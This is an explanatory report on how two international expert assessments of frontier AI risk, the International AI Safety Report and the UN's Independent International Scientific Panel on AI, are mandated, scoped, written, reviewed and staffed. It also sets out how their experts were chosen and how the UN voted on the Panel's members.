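# International Scientific Assessments of Frontier AI Risks: How Expert-Panel Reports Are Written and Governed

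## What a scientific assessment of frontier AI is, and who produces one

A scientific assessment is a structured judgement by experts on what existing research shows, written for decision-makers. The best-known examples are the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. Two groups now produce recurring international assessments of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). One writes the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), a series that the UK government commissioned at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa.

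### How an assessment differs from research, testing, advice and regulation

The countries at Bletchley asked Bengio to summarise the best existing research and identify priorities for further research, without producing new material or making policy or regulatory recommendations. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the statement that launched the series, sets out these terms. The UN General Assembly chose similar terms for the UN Panel in its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the resolution that created the Panel. Member states asked for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" and for an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

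A scientific assessment weighs findings from original research. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measured the length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete, based on how long each task takes a human. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) drew on this line of work. It cited a doubling in task length every four to seven months and concluded that, if the rate holds, AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own, using tools) will soon complete tasks that now take programmers days or weeks. The Panel selected an existing result that matters to governments and stated what would follow from it, without taking any measurements itself.

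Testing examines what a particular model can do, usually before its developer releases it. At Bletchley on 2 November 2023, the UK government used one press release to announce both a plan to test frontier models before and after deployment and a separate report that Bengio would lead. Fewer countries joined the testing plan than supported the report. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union, alongside companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. China supported the report but is not on that list. Assessors use test results as evidence, and part of their job is to judge how far, if at all, they can rely on tests. In the second Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded that performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world.

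Policy advice goes further than an assessment by recommending a course of action. Before the UN Panel existed, the UN received such advice from the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which the Secretary-General convened in 2023. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel describes the earlier group as time-bound and policy-oriented. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a scientific panel, which became the UN Panel, and a global dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly then created both.

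Regulation is legally binding. European Union law, for example, will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mentions that duty as one way to learn how systems behave after release, but it cannot impose such a duty itself.

### General-purpose AI and the frontier

Both bodies deal mainly with general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one thing, such as playing chess or ranking search results. Bengio and colleagues count language systems such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 as general-purpose AI, along with image generators, robot controllers and AI agents. They also include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt such models to many other tasks, such as predicting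 how proteins interact. The UN Panel names general-purpose systems as the main topic of its first report, though the report also covers some task-specific AI.

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) defines it as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the time. The declaration also includes narrow AI with capabilities that could cause harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave out of their 2026 glossary.

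Neither definition sets a fixed threshold, so a model at the frontier when the writers start work may have fallen behind it by the time they publish. An assessment therefore becomes outdated even if everything in it was correct, which is a good reason to repeat it every year.

### The evidence dilemma

Both bodies justify their work by pointing to what they call the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting for evidence that may come too late. AI capabilities change quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about AI's effects on society.

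The two bodies differ slightly in emphasis. Bengio and colleagues describe a risk on each side. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. In its executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI focuses on the second risk, that the evidence may arrive too late to inform a decision, and says little about the risk of premature rules. Someone who read only that summary could mistake the dilemma for an argument for early action, but the fuller definition from Bengio and colleagues supports neither course. The two reports are not independent evidence on this point, since Bengio has a leading role in both.

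Biological weapons are an example of this dilemma. In 2025, several developers tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons, so they released them with additional safeguards. Bengio and colleagues find it difficult to judge how much material barriers still prevent people from obtaining these weapons, and the UN Panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about the actual extent of the risk. A developer that insisted on a firm answer before release would still be holding its models back.

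An assessment cannot remove the dilemma, because it adds no new evidence, but it can show decision-makers which risks they would be acting on without robust evidence. Bengio and colleagues report robust empirical evidence for some harms, including those from AI-generated media. They write that the evidence for risks that may arise from future capabilities consists of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. A minister who knows this can recognise that a decision about the future risks may prove wrong, and design it so that a successor can reverse it.

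The UN Panel also wants an assessment from outside the industry because some developers now set their own risk thresholds for restricting a model's deployment, without standardised evaluation or external verification. Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

### The Bletchley mandate and what followed

The Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed on 1 November 2023, commits them to the general aim of "building a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of AI safety risks, but does not mention the Safety Report. The mandate for the report came a day later, according to the UK government's account of the summit (2023), and its terms are in a separate statement that the UK published as chair. In that statement, 29 countries and the European Union agreed to support the report, while the UK commissioned Bengio and undertook to provide a Secretariat,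 the staff who organise the work. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Rishi Sunak said the way governments had set up the IPCC had inspired the idea for the report.

The countries asked for less than they eventually got. The statement describes a single report, due before the next summit, with a "narrowly defined scope" covering research on frontier models. Governments did want to sustain their shared understanding as capabilities grew, but the text contains no promise of an annual series. The main dates since then are these:

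- May 2024: Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, presents the interim report, the work of 75 experts, for the summit in Seoul. The writers call research on general-purpose AI "not yet settled science".
- September 2024: UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact, which includes a decision to create a scientific panel on AI.
- January 2025: Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, presents the first full edition, now with 96 experts, ahead of the summit in Paris.
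- 26 August 2025: The General Assembly adopts resolution 79/325 by consensus. It creates the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting at which the Panel presents its report.
- October and November 2025: The Safety Report team issues two Key Updates, short publications between the annual editions.
- 3 February 2026: The second Safety Report appears, with contributions from over 100 experts.
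- February 2026: The General Assembly appoints the 40 members of the UN Panel, who hold their first meeting on 3 March.
- 1 July 2026: The UN Panel publishes the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, less than four months after that first meeting and five days before the first Global Dialogue opens in Geneva.

UN officials describe the Panel as a "standing" mechanism, in contrast to one-off reports and time-limited initiatives. It has a firmer legal footing than the Safety Report, which grew out of a summit host's statement. But neither founding text guarantees that reports will continue indefinitely. UN Panel members serve three-year terms, and the UN General Assembly may decide at a review due in 2027 whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference.

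### What each body covers

The scope of the Safety Report first widened and then narrowed. The Bletchley statement confined the work to frontier AI, but the interim report had sections on bias, the environment, privacy and copyright. When the interim report came out, the UK government expected the final version to expand into other areas and give "a comprehensive view of advanced AI risks". The full January 2025 edition kept all four subjects.

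The 2026 edition dropped them. Bengio and colleagues now concentrate on "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. These include some that have already harmed people, such as AI-generated intimate imagery and AI-assisted cyberattacks.

Bengio says the change followed extensive consultation, and the team gives several reasons for it. He argues in his foreword that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and the team adds in the introduction that the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest. The team also notes that governments singled out frontier AI in the Bletchley Declaration, and it wants to complement assessments of AI's broader effects, such as the UN Panel's.

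The original mandate and the division of labour explain the decision better than uncertainty alone does, because environmental effects are uncertain too. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists them among its evidence gaps because nobody has standardised how to measure AI's energy use, water use and waste across its full life cycle. The 2026 edition comes closer than either of its predecessors to what the countries asked for in their statement of November 2023.

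The UN Panel has a broader remit than the Safety Report. The General Assembly asked it to cover opportunities as well as risks and impacts, whereas the Safety Report acknowledges benefits but does not aim to assess them. The Panel grouped its first findings into seven domains, including economic implications, human rights and democracy, and child safety. The table compares the two on subjects where their coverage differs or has changed.

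| Subject | Safety Report, January 2025 | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Own section | No section | In several findings |
| Environment | Own section | No section | In one of the seven domains |
| Privacy | Own section | No section | Under human rights |
| Copyright | Own section | No section | No domain of its own |
| Market concentration | Own section | No section | Own finding |
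| Global divide in AI development | Own section | No section | Own finding |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Own section | Own section | Outside the military domain only |
| Human autonomy | No section | Own section | In one of the seven domains |
| Military AI | No section | No section | Outside the mandate |

The UN Panel therefore now covers most of the abandoned subjects, though not always at length. Its preliminary report covers seven domains in 46 pages, excluding references, while the second Safety Report spends about 150 pages on a narrower field. When Bengio's team published without these subjects in February 2026, the UN Panel had not yet met, and nearly five months passed before it published anything about them. Copyright is the least prominent of these subjects. It does not appear in the title of any domain, in the list of evidence gaps or, unlike the environment, among the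 subjects the Panel has named for its thematic briefs, the short assessments it can issue outside its annual report.

Military AI is a different kind of gap because governments created it deliberately, and they tightened the wording as they negotiated. In the third revision of the United Nations' draft resolution, *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the non-military focus applied to the resolution itself. The fourth revision, of 17 July 2025, extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the final text kept that wording. The General Assembly addresses military AI separately in resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, which excludes the civilian domain.

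The same general-purpose model can serve a hospital or an army, so some subjects fall on both sides of the line between civilian and military uses. For example, the UN Panel discusses the malicious use of chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors, but treats the risk as outside its mandate wherever the military domain is concerned. Lethal autonomous weapons are entirely outside its mandate. The Safety Report has no section on them either, although its founding statement contains no such exclusion.

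## Who writes the reports and who has the last word

The Safety Report has a single Chair, Yoshua Bengio, who is responsible for the whole text. The UN Panel's 40 members, including Bengio, write their report together, and its two co-chairs have no special power over the wording. Bengio therefore probably has the final say over the Safety Report but no more say than any other member over the UN Panel's report.

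### Roles in the 2026 Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues list the contributors to the second Safety Report by role. The numbers in this table are counts of the names on those lists.

| Role | Number | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | Leads the writers and carries ultimate responsibility |
| Lead writers | 2 | Lead the writing under the Chair |
| Chapter leads | 3 | Lead the writing alongside the lead writers |
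| Core writers | 4 | Write, and consider reviewers' comments |
| Writing group | 24 | Write, and consider reviewers' comments |
| Advisers to the Chair | 2 | Advised during planning, then became consultants to the team |
| Senior Advisers | 24 | Comment on the consolidated draft |
| Expert Advisory Panel | Nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations | Advise the Chair and comment on the consolidated draft |
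| Informal reviewers | 71 people | Comment as individuals |
| Civil society reviewers | 30 organisations | Comment on the consolidated draft |
| Industry reviewers | 18 companies | Comment on the consolidated draft |
| Secretariat | 14 | Organises the work |

Under the Chair, 33 people wrote the report. The lead writers were Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria. Maksym Andriushchenko, Ben Bucknall and Malcolm Murray were chapter leads. Each probably led one of the report's three chapters, though the list does not match names to chapters. It also does not include how a core writer's job differs from a writing group member's.

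The 24 Senior Advisers include some of the best-known names in the field, such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu. They have less influence than their title suggests. Hinton could comment on the draft, as could a reviewer from a trade association, and the writers were free to decline either's advice.

Governments and international organisations nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, which advises the Chair on content. Bengio and colleagues write that the panel "provided technical feedback only". Nominees can point out an error or a missing study, but Bengio and colleagues describe no stage at which panel members vote on or approve the text.

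Nine members of the Secretariat came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and the other five came from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. Bengio and colleagues do not detail the Secretariat's tasks, but they list its staff separately from the writers. Enquiries about the report go to a Secretariat address at the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

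According to one statement, the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content, under the Chair's leadership. According to another, the Chair has ultimate responsibility for the report. The two do not fit together perfectly, and neither settles who decides if Bengio, the Chair, and a chapter lead disagree about a sentence. Bengio most likely does, since it would be strange to hold him responsible for text he could not change. Even so, according to the disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent his own views.

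### One subsection from plan to publication

Planning began in February 2025, the month after the first full edition came out. Until July, Bengio's two advisers for this phase were Sören Mindermann of Mila and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a think tank. The team probably chose its narrower scope during these months, although Bengio and colleagues don't say when.

Some of the report's 33 writers drafted the subsection on biological and chemical risks, which takes up about seven pages. They had to judge how much AI models help novices to develop weapons, a question that developers' own tests in 2025 had left open. The contributor list gives only the writers' affiliations, so readers cannot tell from it whether a biologist wrote the subsection.

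Early drafts went to outside subject specialists, probably the 71 people whom Bengio and colleagues thank as informal reviewers, again without saying who read what. For a subject like biological weapons, this may be the most valuable check. Someone with laboratory experience can tell the writers whether novices fail at the step a model explains well or at something no text can teach. Arguments are also easier to rebuild at this stage than after the chapters have been assembled.

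The writers then combined the chapters into a consolidated draft and sent it to three groups:

- the Expert Advisory Panel;
- the Senior Advisers;
- representatives of industry and civil society.

These reviewers had a much larger text to read, covering subjects from labour markets to open-weight models (models that anyone can download), though a specialist could still concentrate on a few pages. The civil society reviewers included RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and the industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Such companies know their own test results better than anyone else does, but they also have an interest in how the subsection is worded.

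Five of the 30 civil society organisations that took part in this review also employed one of the writers, including the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and SaferAI, where Murray works. Review by a writer's colleagues is still useful, but it is less independent than a reader might assume from the long list of reviewers.

Finally, the writers and the Chair considered the comments and adopted them "where appropriate". Suppose a government's nominee thought the subsection exaggerated the danger of biological weapons, and a civil society reviewer thought it understated the danger. The writers could side with either of them, describe the disagreement or leave the text unchanged. Bengio and colleagues do not mention that any number of objections would force a change, or that the writers had to reply to reviewers. The report came out about seven months after the planning phase ended.

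### The undocumented part of the review

Bengio and colleagues document who took part and the order of the main steps. They give no dates for the drafting or either round of review, and they do not say how many comments there were or how many led to changes in the text. Their description of the process does not mention publishing the comments or the writers' replies.

This matters most where the evidence is weak. Readers can check a sentence on biological weapons if it rests on many consistent studies, but if it rests on the writers' judgement of a few inconclusive tests, they would also want to know who objected to it and why the objection failed. They could see in the comments and replies whether a company had asked for softer wording and whether the writers had agreed.

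If the comments stay private, a government's nominee may be franker, because their ministry will never read them, and a company may share more about its tests. The team could keep much of this openness by publishing the comments without names once the report is out. The writers' replies need even less protection, because the writers have already put their names to the report.

### How the team changed over three editions

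The number of experts grew with each edition, from 75 in 2024 to over 100 in 2026. These totals include advisers, so they overstate how many people drafted the text. In 2026, about a third of the experts were writers.

The division of labour changed more than the totals did. Mindermann, as scientific lead, and Privitera, as lead writer, had run the drafting of both earlier editions. The 2026 edition had no scientific lead. Two lead writers worked directly under the Chair, with three chapter leads and four core writers below them. Bengio kept Mindermann and Privitera on as advisers to the new team during the planning phase.

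The new structure suits a yearly publication. A single lead writer has to know every subject well enough to edit it, and the whole edition suffers if that person falls ill or leaves. Chapter leads can work in parallel, but the lead writers and the Chair then have to make sure the chapters agree with one another.

### The UN Panel's members as authors

The UN Panel's members are expected to write its report themselves, without a separate writing team. In the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), member states required every candidate to commit to taking a substantial part in meetings, drafting and reviewing.

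The computer scientists Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany were Senior Advisers to the 2026 Safety Report and are also members of the UN Panel. As Senior Advisers they could comment on text that others had written, whereas on the Panel they draft the text themselves and can refuse to put their names to the result.

At their first meeting, in March 2026, the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs, following the General Assembly's rule that one co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The members may also elect up to three vice-chairs, but the member list in the panel's preliminary report does not mark anyone as a vice-chair.

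The co-chairs have modest powers. Under the resolution, they discuss the Panel's work with the General Assembly up to twice a year, and according to the preliminary report, they facilitated the Panel's meetings. The Panel as a whole is responsible for the content, and neither text assigns that responsibility to the co-chairs.

### Seven working groups and an editorial group

The General Assembly let the Panel set up working groups "as needed". Bengio explained how the members had used this freedom when he and Ressa briefed the Assembly on 19 June 2026. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) is an automatic transcript of the briefing, not an official UN record, so some details may be wrong, but the main points are clear enough and fit with what the Panel published two weeks later.

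The members formed seven working groups, and the seven domains of the preliminary report match them:

- the science of AI and where the technology is heading
- uses of AI in research, healthcare, teaching and farming
- effects on the economy
- security, systems and effects on the environment
- democracy, human rights and the information people rely on
- child safety, personal autonomy, and the flourishing of individuals and cultures
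- the governance, management and reliability of AI

Members ranked the groups and chose the one where they thought their expertise would be most useful. Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept the work on schedule, circulated drafts and raised problems at a weekly meeting of the whole Panel. Bengio stressed that facilitators had no extra say in the discussions. Any member could attend another group's meetings and read its drafts. The Panel unanimously agreed on this rule to keep groups from working in isolation or duplicating each other's work.

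The members met in person in Madrid for three days in April and discussed the report's structure and scope. They also created a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent editorial decisions and ensure that every task was done. The editorial group met weekly, and any other member could join. In effect, these volunteers did part of the job that lead writers do for the Safety Report, but they didn't have the title or authority of lead writers.

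The Panel held over 60 virtual meetings in about three months, and Bengio estimated that most members attended two or three a week. Ressa told the General Assembly that every member had put in much more time than expected. Paid staff writing a safety report could work at that pace every year, but it is less certain that 40 experts with other jobs will keep it up for a three-year term.

The Panel's process differs most from the Safety Report's in outside review. The General Assembly allows the Panel to consult external experts informally. Bengio told the delegates that the Panel might set up a way to consult non-members, and the Panel presents its preliminary report as a foundation for wider consultation. Neither he nor the report describes outside review of the draft before publication.

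The UN Panel's treatment of biological weapons shows why outside review could matter. The Panel calls the extent of the risk uncertain, but it also states that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents. Only the Panel's own members seem to have reviewed that statement, whereas subject specialists and three other groups of reviewers could challenge the Safety Report's pages on the topic. When Ressa listed the Panel members' professions for the General Assembly, she mentioned physicists, doctors, lawyers and several others, but no biologists or chemists. Her list was informal and may have left some out. Still, on a subject this specialised, asking a few outsiders to read the statement would have been an easy precaution.

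### The UN Panel's secretariat

The preliminary report lists 21 people in the Panel's secretariat. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Under-Secretary-General for Digital and Emerging Technologies, coordinates the secretariat. Eight staff from his office handle coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. Three people from the United Nations University provide "editing and drafting support". The other nine are rapporteurs from other parts of the UN, including its telecommunications agency, its human rights office and UNESCO.

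According to the United Nations, the secretariat supports the scientific work but does not direct it. It provides logistical and administrative help, and substantive help if the Panel asks. The Panel's findings do not need UN review or approval. Helping is hardest to separate from directing in the work of the three people who help with drafting, because turning notes into sentences involves small decisions about emphasis.

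The Panel tried to address this in a footnote. The drafting staff report to the Panel on content and to the United Nations University on administrative matters. They must also share their work with the rest of the secretariat, so UN officials can see it before publication, but the footnote does not give those officials the right to change it. The footnote does not cover the nine rapporteurs, and the Panel does not explain what they do.

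Governments had argued over who should provide this support. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, reports that member states did not want to entrust it to Gill's office and preferred to draw on the wider UN system. The resolution therefore calls for "system-wide capacities". In practice, Gill's office coordinates the secretariat and accounts for nine of the 21 names, including Gill, while the rest of the UN supplies the rapporteurs and drafting staff.

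### Sign-off without a veto

In Madrid, the members discussed what would happen if one of them disagreed so strongly with a conclusion that it held up the report. They decided that each member would read the complete final text and either sign off or refuse. A refusal would appear at the end of the report but would not stop publication. Nobody refused. Bengio summed up the rule for the General Assembly by saying that no one can veto what the majority of members think.

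This gives the majority the last word, but it is not clear how large that majority must be. Bengio spoke of including points on which "a sufficient majority" agreed, but gave no figure. The preliminary report claims a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. A member who objected to a sentence about biological weapons, for example, could challenge it during drafting. If that failed, they could let it stand or register their disagreement at the end.

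Formal rules of procedure could settle such questions, but the Panel does not appear to have published any. The Council on Foreign Relations traces the problem to the founding resolution, which did not set out how the Panel's rules and working methods would be decided. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague text. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, a plenary of member states decides the rules of procedure.

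The vagueness let the Panel's members invent a sign-off rule in April and use it by the end of June, without waiting for governments to negotiate one. But they could change it just as quickly before the next report, and outsiders might not notice. The Panel could avoid this by publishing its current practice, including the size of the majority it needs. It could do so without giving governments any control over the procedure.

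### A strong chair or 40 authors

The publication dates don't show that a strong chair makes a report faster to produce, even though one person can settle an argument that might occupy 40 people for weeks. The Safety Report took a year from the start of planning to publication. The UN Panel took four months to produce a report about a third as long, so the two reports progressed at almost the same number of pages per month.

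The comparison somewhat favors the UN Panel. Its members called their report preliminary and did not try to be comprehensive. They also relied, Ressa told the General Assembly, on the Safety Report's synthesis of AI's impacts and risks. The Safety Report team spent some of its year planning, running two rounds of review and issuing two Key Updates, so more people had reviewed its text. The evidence so far shows that 40 authors can finish a short report by a tight deadline, but not that they could produce a long, externally reviewed one at the same speed.

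A strong chair has a clearer advantage in coherence. The Chair and lead writers of the Safety Report can cut a repeated argument or make two chapters use a word in the same way. They also had a copyeditor and help with checking citations. The UN Panel's report shows signs of seven groups working under time pressure. Its reference list includes the 2026 Safety Report twice under different numbers and one study of machine translation in healthcare three times. Its disclaimer describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably a mistake for "not unanimous". These slips do not make any finding wrong, but they suggest that no one person had the time or authority to edit the whole text.

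Reaching agreement among 40 authors also affects what the report contains. Ressa told the General Assembly that a group this large builds "toward the center", and that delegates should treat the result as the minimum of the Panel's concern. A chair who has the last word can keep an important point that a large group would have negotiated away. If his judgement is poor, he can also keep a bad one, and the Safety Report's reviewers have no formal means of stopping him. On the UN Panel, the other 39 members can outvote either co-chair. This protection matters more than usual because a mistake by Bengio could otherwise appear in both reports.

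Accountability is harder to judge, because each body has strengths the other lacks. If the Safety Report contains a serious error, readers know that Bengio is responsible. The UN Panel's 40 members share responsibility for an error in their report, but none of them has to agree with the sentence that contains it, and the membership list does not show who belonged to which working group.

On the other hand, the UN Panel's co-chairs have to explain themselves in public. At the June briefing, the European Union's delegate asked how the Panel settles scientific disagreements, and Bengio described the sign-off rule in reply, according to UN Transcripts. The preliminary report's section on process does not mention that rule, so it might have remained unknown if the delegate had not asked. Bengio and colleagues describe no comparable hearing for the Safety Report, where a similar question could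 reveal how the writers handled their reviewers' comments.

The Safety Report's model seems better for a report that decision-makers will search for answers on particular risks, mainly because specialists check each subject and a few people edit the whole. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could adopt much of this without giving up collective authorship. It could appoint two or three members as editors, name the members who wrote on each domain and send its draft to outside specialists. Lack of time was the obvious obstacle in 2026. The Panel plans its next annual report for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, about ten months after the first was published.

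## How the experts are chosen

A panel can make three separate claims about its members: that they are competent, that they represent countries or regions, and that together they cover the disciplines its subject requires. Sonia Livingstone, a British member of the UN Panel, is a leading researcher on children's rights online, a field hardly anyone else on the Panel covers. Her expertise does not help the Panel judge whether a test measures a model's ability to assist a cyberattack. She does not represent the UK either, because members serve in a personal capacity.

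Selecting for one of these qualities can make it harder to get another. The UN allows no more than two Panel members of any nationality. If the Panel needed someone who had tested models for biological risks, and the best candidates were all American, the UN could not appoint any of them once two other Americans had seats. Such a rule does more harm when fewer people are qualified. Most countries have good computer scientists, so a geographical rule barely lowers the general standard. But far fewer people have tested frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and they probably work in a handful of countries.

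The Safety Report avoids part of this problem by dividing the jobs between groups. Bengio chooses the writers and Senior Advisers for their expertise, while governments and international organisations choose the Expert Advisory Panel. The UN relies on the same 40 people for all of these jobs.

### Nomination to the Expert Advisory Panel

The rules for the first report, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give the Chair the final decision on who joins the writing group. The Secretariat advises him and handles recruitment. He should draw on a range of backgrounds and views, but the rules do not require an open call or any quota.

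Each country names its own representative to the advisory panel, working with the Secretariat. The rules set no qualifications for these nominees, and governments do not have to explain their choices.

At least 18 of the 31 people nominated to advise Bengio worked for a government, a public agency or an international organisation, according to the UK government's list, updated on 4 July 2025. Canada nominated its chief science advisor, Türkiye the head of foreign relations at its industry ministry, and the United States a lawyer from its Department of Commerce. Seven nominees worked at universities or research institutes, counting the South Korean professor Kyoung Mu Lee, whose entry repeats the Nigerian nominee's job title, apparently by mistake. Two were company executives, and the other four worked for advisory councils and similar bodies.

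A ministry lawyer is unlikely to notice a flaw in a study of model testing. But according to the same UK government page, nominees are also meant to share and promote the report's findings in their own countries, and an official in the right ministry can probably do that better than a professor. The nominees therefore support the report's claim to represent countries more than its claim to competence, which rests mainly on the writers and specialist reviewers.

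Relying on governments to name experts also leaves places unfilled. Australia and the Philippines had not yet named anyone in July 2025, five months after planning for the second edition began.

### The country lists from 2024 to 2026

When the UK government announced the first advisory panel in *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, Bengio promised that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in" writing the report. In practice, their nominees comment on drafts. The panel has hardly changed since then.

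| Date | Countries | International organisations | United States included |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, interim report | 30 | EU, UN | Yes |
| January 2025, first full edition | 30 | EU, OECD, UN | Yes |
| July 2025, UK government list | 30 | EU, OECD, UN | Yes |
| February 2026, second edition | 29 | EU, OECD, UN | No |

The 2024 rules call for a review of the panel's membership after every AI safety summit, but no country joined in two years. The only new member was the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, and the only member to leave was the United States. Which governments have a nominee still depends on which ones the UK invited to Bletchley in 2023. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are the only African countries with a nominee.

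Bengio listed Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce as the United States' nominee in both earlier editions, the interim report and the January 2025 report. By July 2025 the department's lawyer, Abby Warren, had replaced him. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) still counted 30 countries in the first Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The United States therefore probably left between then and February 2026, when Bengio and colleagues published a list without it.

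Bengio told the press that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment, so there is no official explanation. The nominees only advise, so it is unclear what signing would have meant, but the government probably refused to let its name appear on the list.

The United States seems more likely to have wanted to avoid international commitments in general than to have disliked the text. It had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. Nine days after the Safety Report came out, it also voted against appointing the members of the UN Panel, before the Panel had written anything.

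The loss of the American nominee left the report without an official who could take its findings into the government of the country where most of the leading developers are based. The report still draws on American science, as nine of the 33 writers of the 2026 edition work at US universities.

The US government has since dropped its request that US developers not share new models with the UK AI Security Institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relays a report in the Telegraph. The institute supplies most of the Safety Report's Secretariat, but the change concerns testing, and it is too early to expect an American name on the next list.

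### From over 2,600 applicants to 40 members

The UN let people from any country apply. Its open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, or about 65 for each seat. The United Nations describes the selection as a two-step judgement. It assessed all candidates for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, then chose 40 on the basis of:

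- that expertise;
- an interdisciplinary perspective;
- geographical and gender balance;
- the inclusion of candidates from both developing and developed countries.

It also gave "due consideration" to nominations from member states. A government could therefore support a candidate, but it could not fill a seat directly, the way it can on the Safety Report's advisory panel.

According to Inquirer Plus, a Philippine news site, three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and UNESCO. Secretary-General António Guterres called this review independent. It was presumably independent of governments, but the three bodies that screened the candidates also supply staff to the Panel's secretariat.

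IISD, a Canadian think tank, reports that Guterres announced his list of 40 nominees on 4 February 2026. The General Assembly approved it eight days later. Members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. Because all 40 terms end on the same day, the Panel could lose all its experienced members at once unless some return.

### The General Assembly vote

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Panel through a resolution adopted without a vote. The United States could have requested a vote but did not. According to the UN record of that meeting, it cast the only vote against a different text, on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States. In February 2026 it requested a recorded vote on the Panel's members.

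The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the UN meeting record. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not take part. US allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list, and so did Russia and China, according to Newsday. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote.

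The United States raised at least three objections to the Panel. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* quotes the US complaint that the Panel was an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Inquirer Plus reports that the US delegate also refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and criticised "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

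The charge of overreach is about what the UN should do, so choosing different members could not have answered it. The Panel cannot make rules, so governments are not ceding any authority over AI to it. The delegate who objected to authoritarian influence may have had China and Russia in mind. Their nationals hold three of the 40 seats and can argue for softer wording, but they have no veto.

The complaint about transparency is stronger. The UN published its criteria, the number of applicants and the names of those it chose, but in its FAQ it does not explain how it weighed expertise against geography or gender, or say which members governments had nominated. A rejected applicant could not tell from this whether the reviewers had found someone better or had already filled the places for that nationality. The Safety Report is no more open, since its rules do not require Bengio or the governments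 to give reasons for their choices.

Ukraine's abstention shows a drawback of voting on all 40 names together. According to Digital Watch, Ukraine supported the Panel but saw a potential conflict of interest in an expert Russia had nominated. It could hardly oppose that one appointment without also withholding support from the other 39.

### The make-up of the UN Panel

The counts below group people by nationality, main employer and main field, based on the short biographies in the UN's *Panel Members*. Some people fit more than one category, so another reader might classify a few of them differently.

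| | Members |
|---|---|
| Region | Western Europe and others 15, Asia-Pacific 10, Africa 8, Latin America and the Caribbean 4, Eastern Europe 3 |
| Sex | Men 21, women 19 |
| Main employer | Universities 27, companies 7, other research institutes and national programmes 4, non-profit organisations 1, news media 1 |
| Main field | Computing, AI and engineering 32, physics 2, and one each in medicine, economics, AI governance, philosophy, media research and journalism |

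The regions are the UN's own groups. "Western Europe and others" includes Australia, Canada, Israel, Türkiye and the United States.

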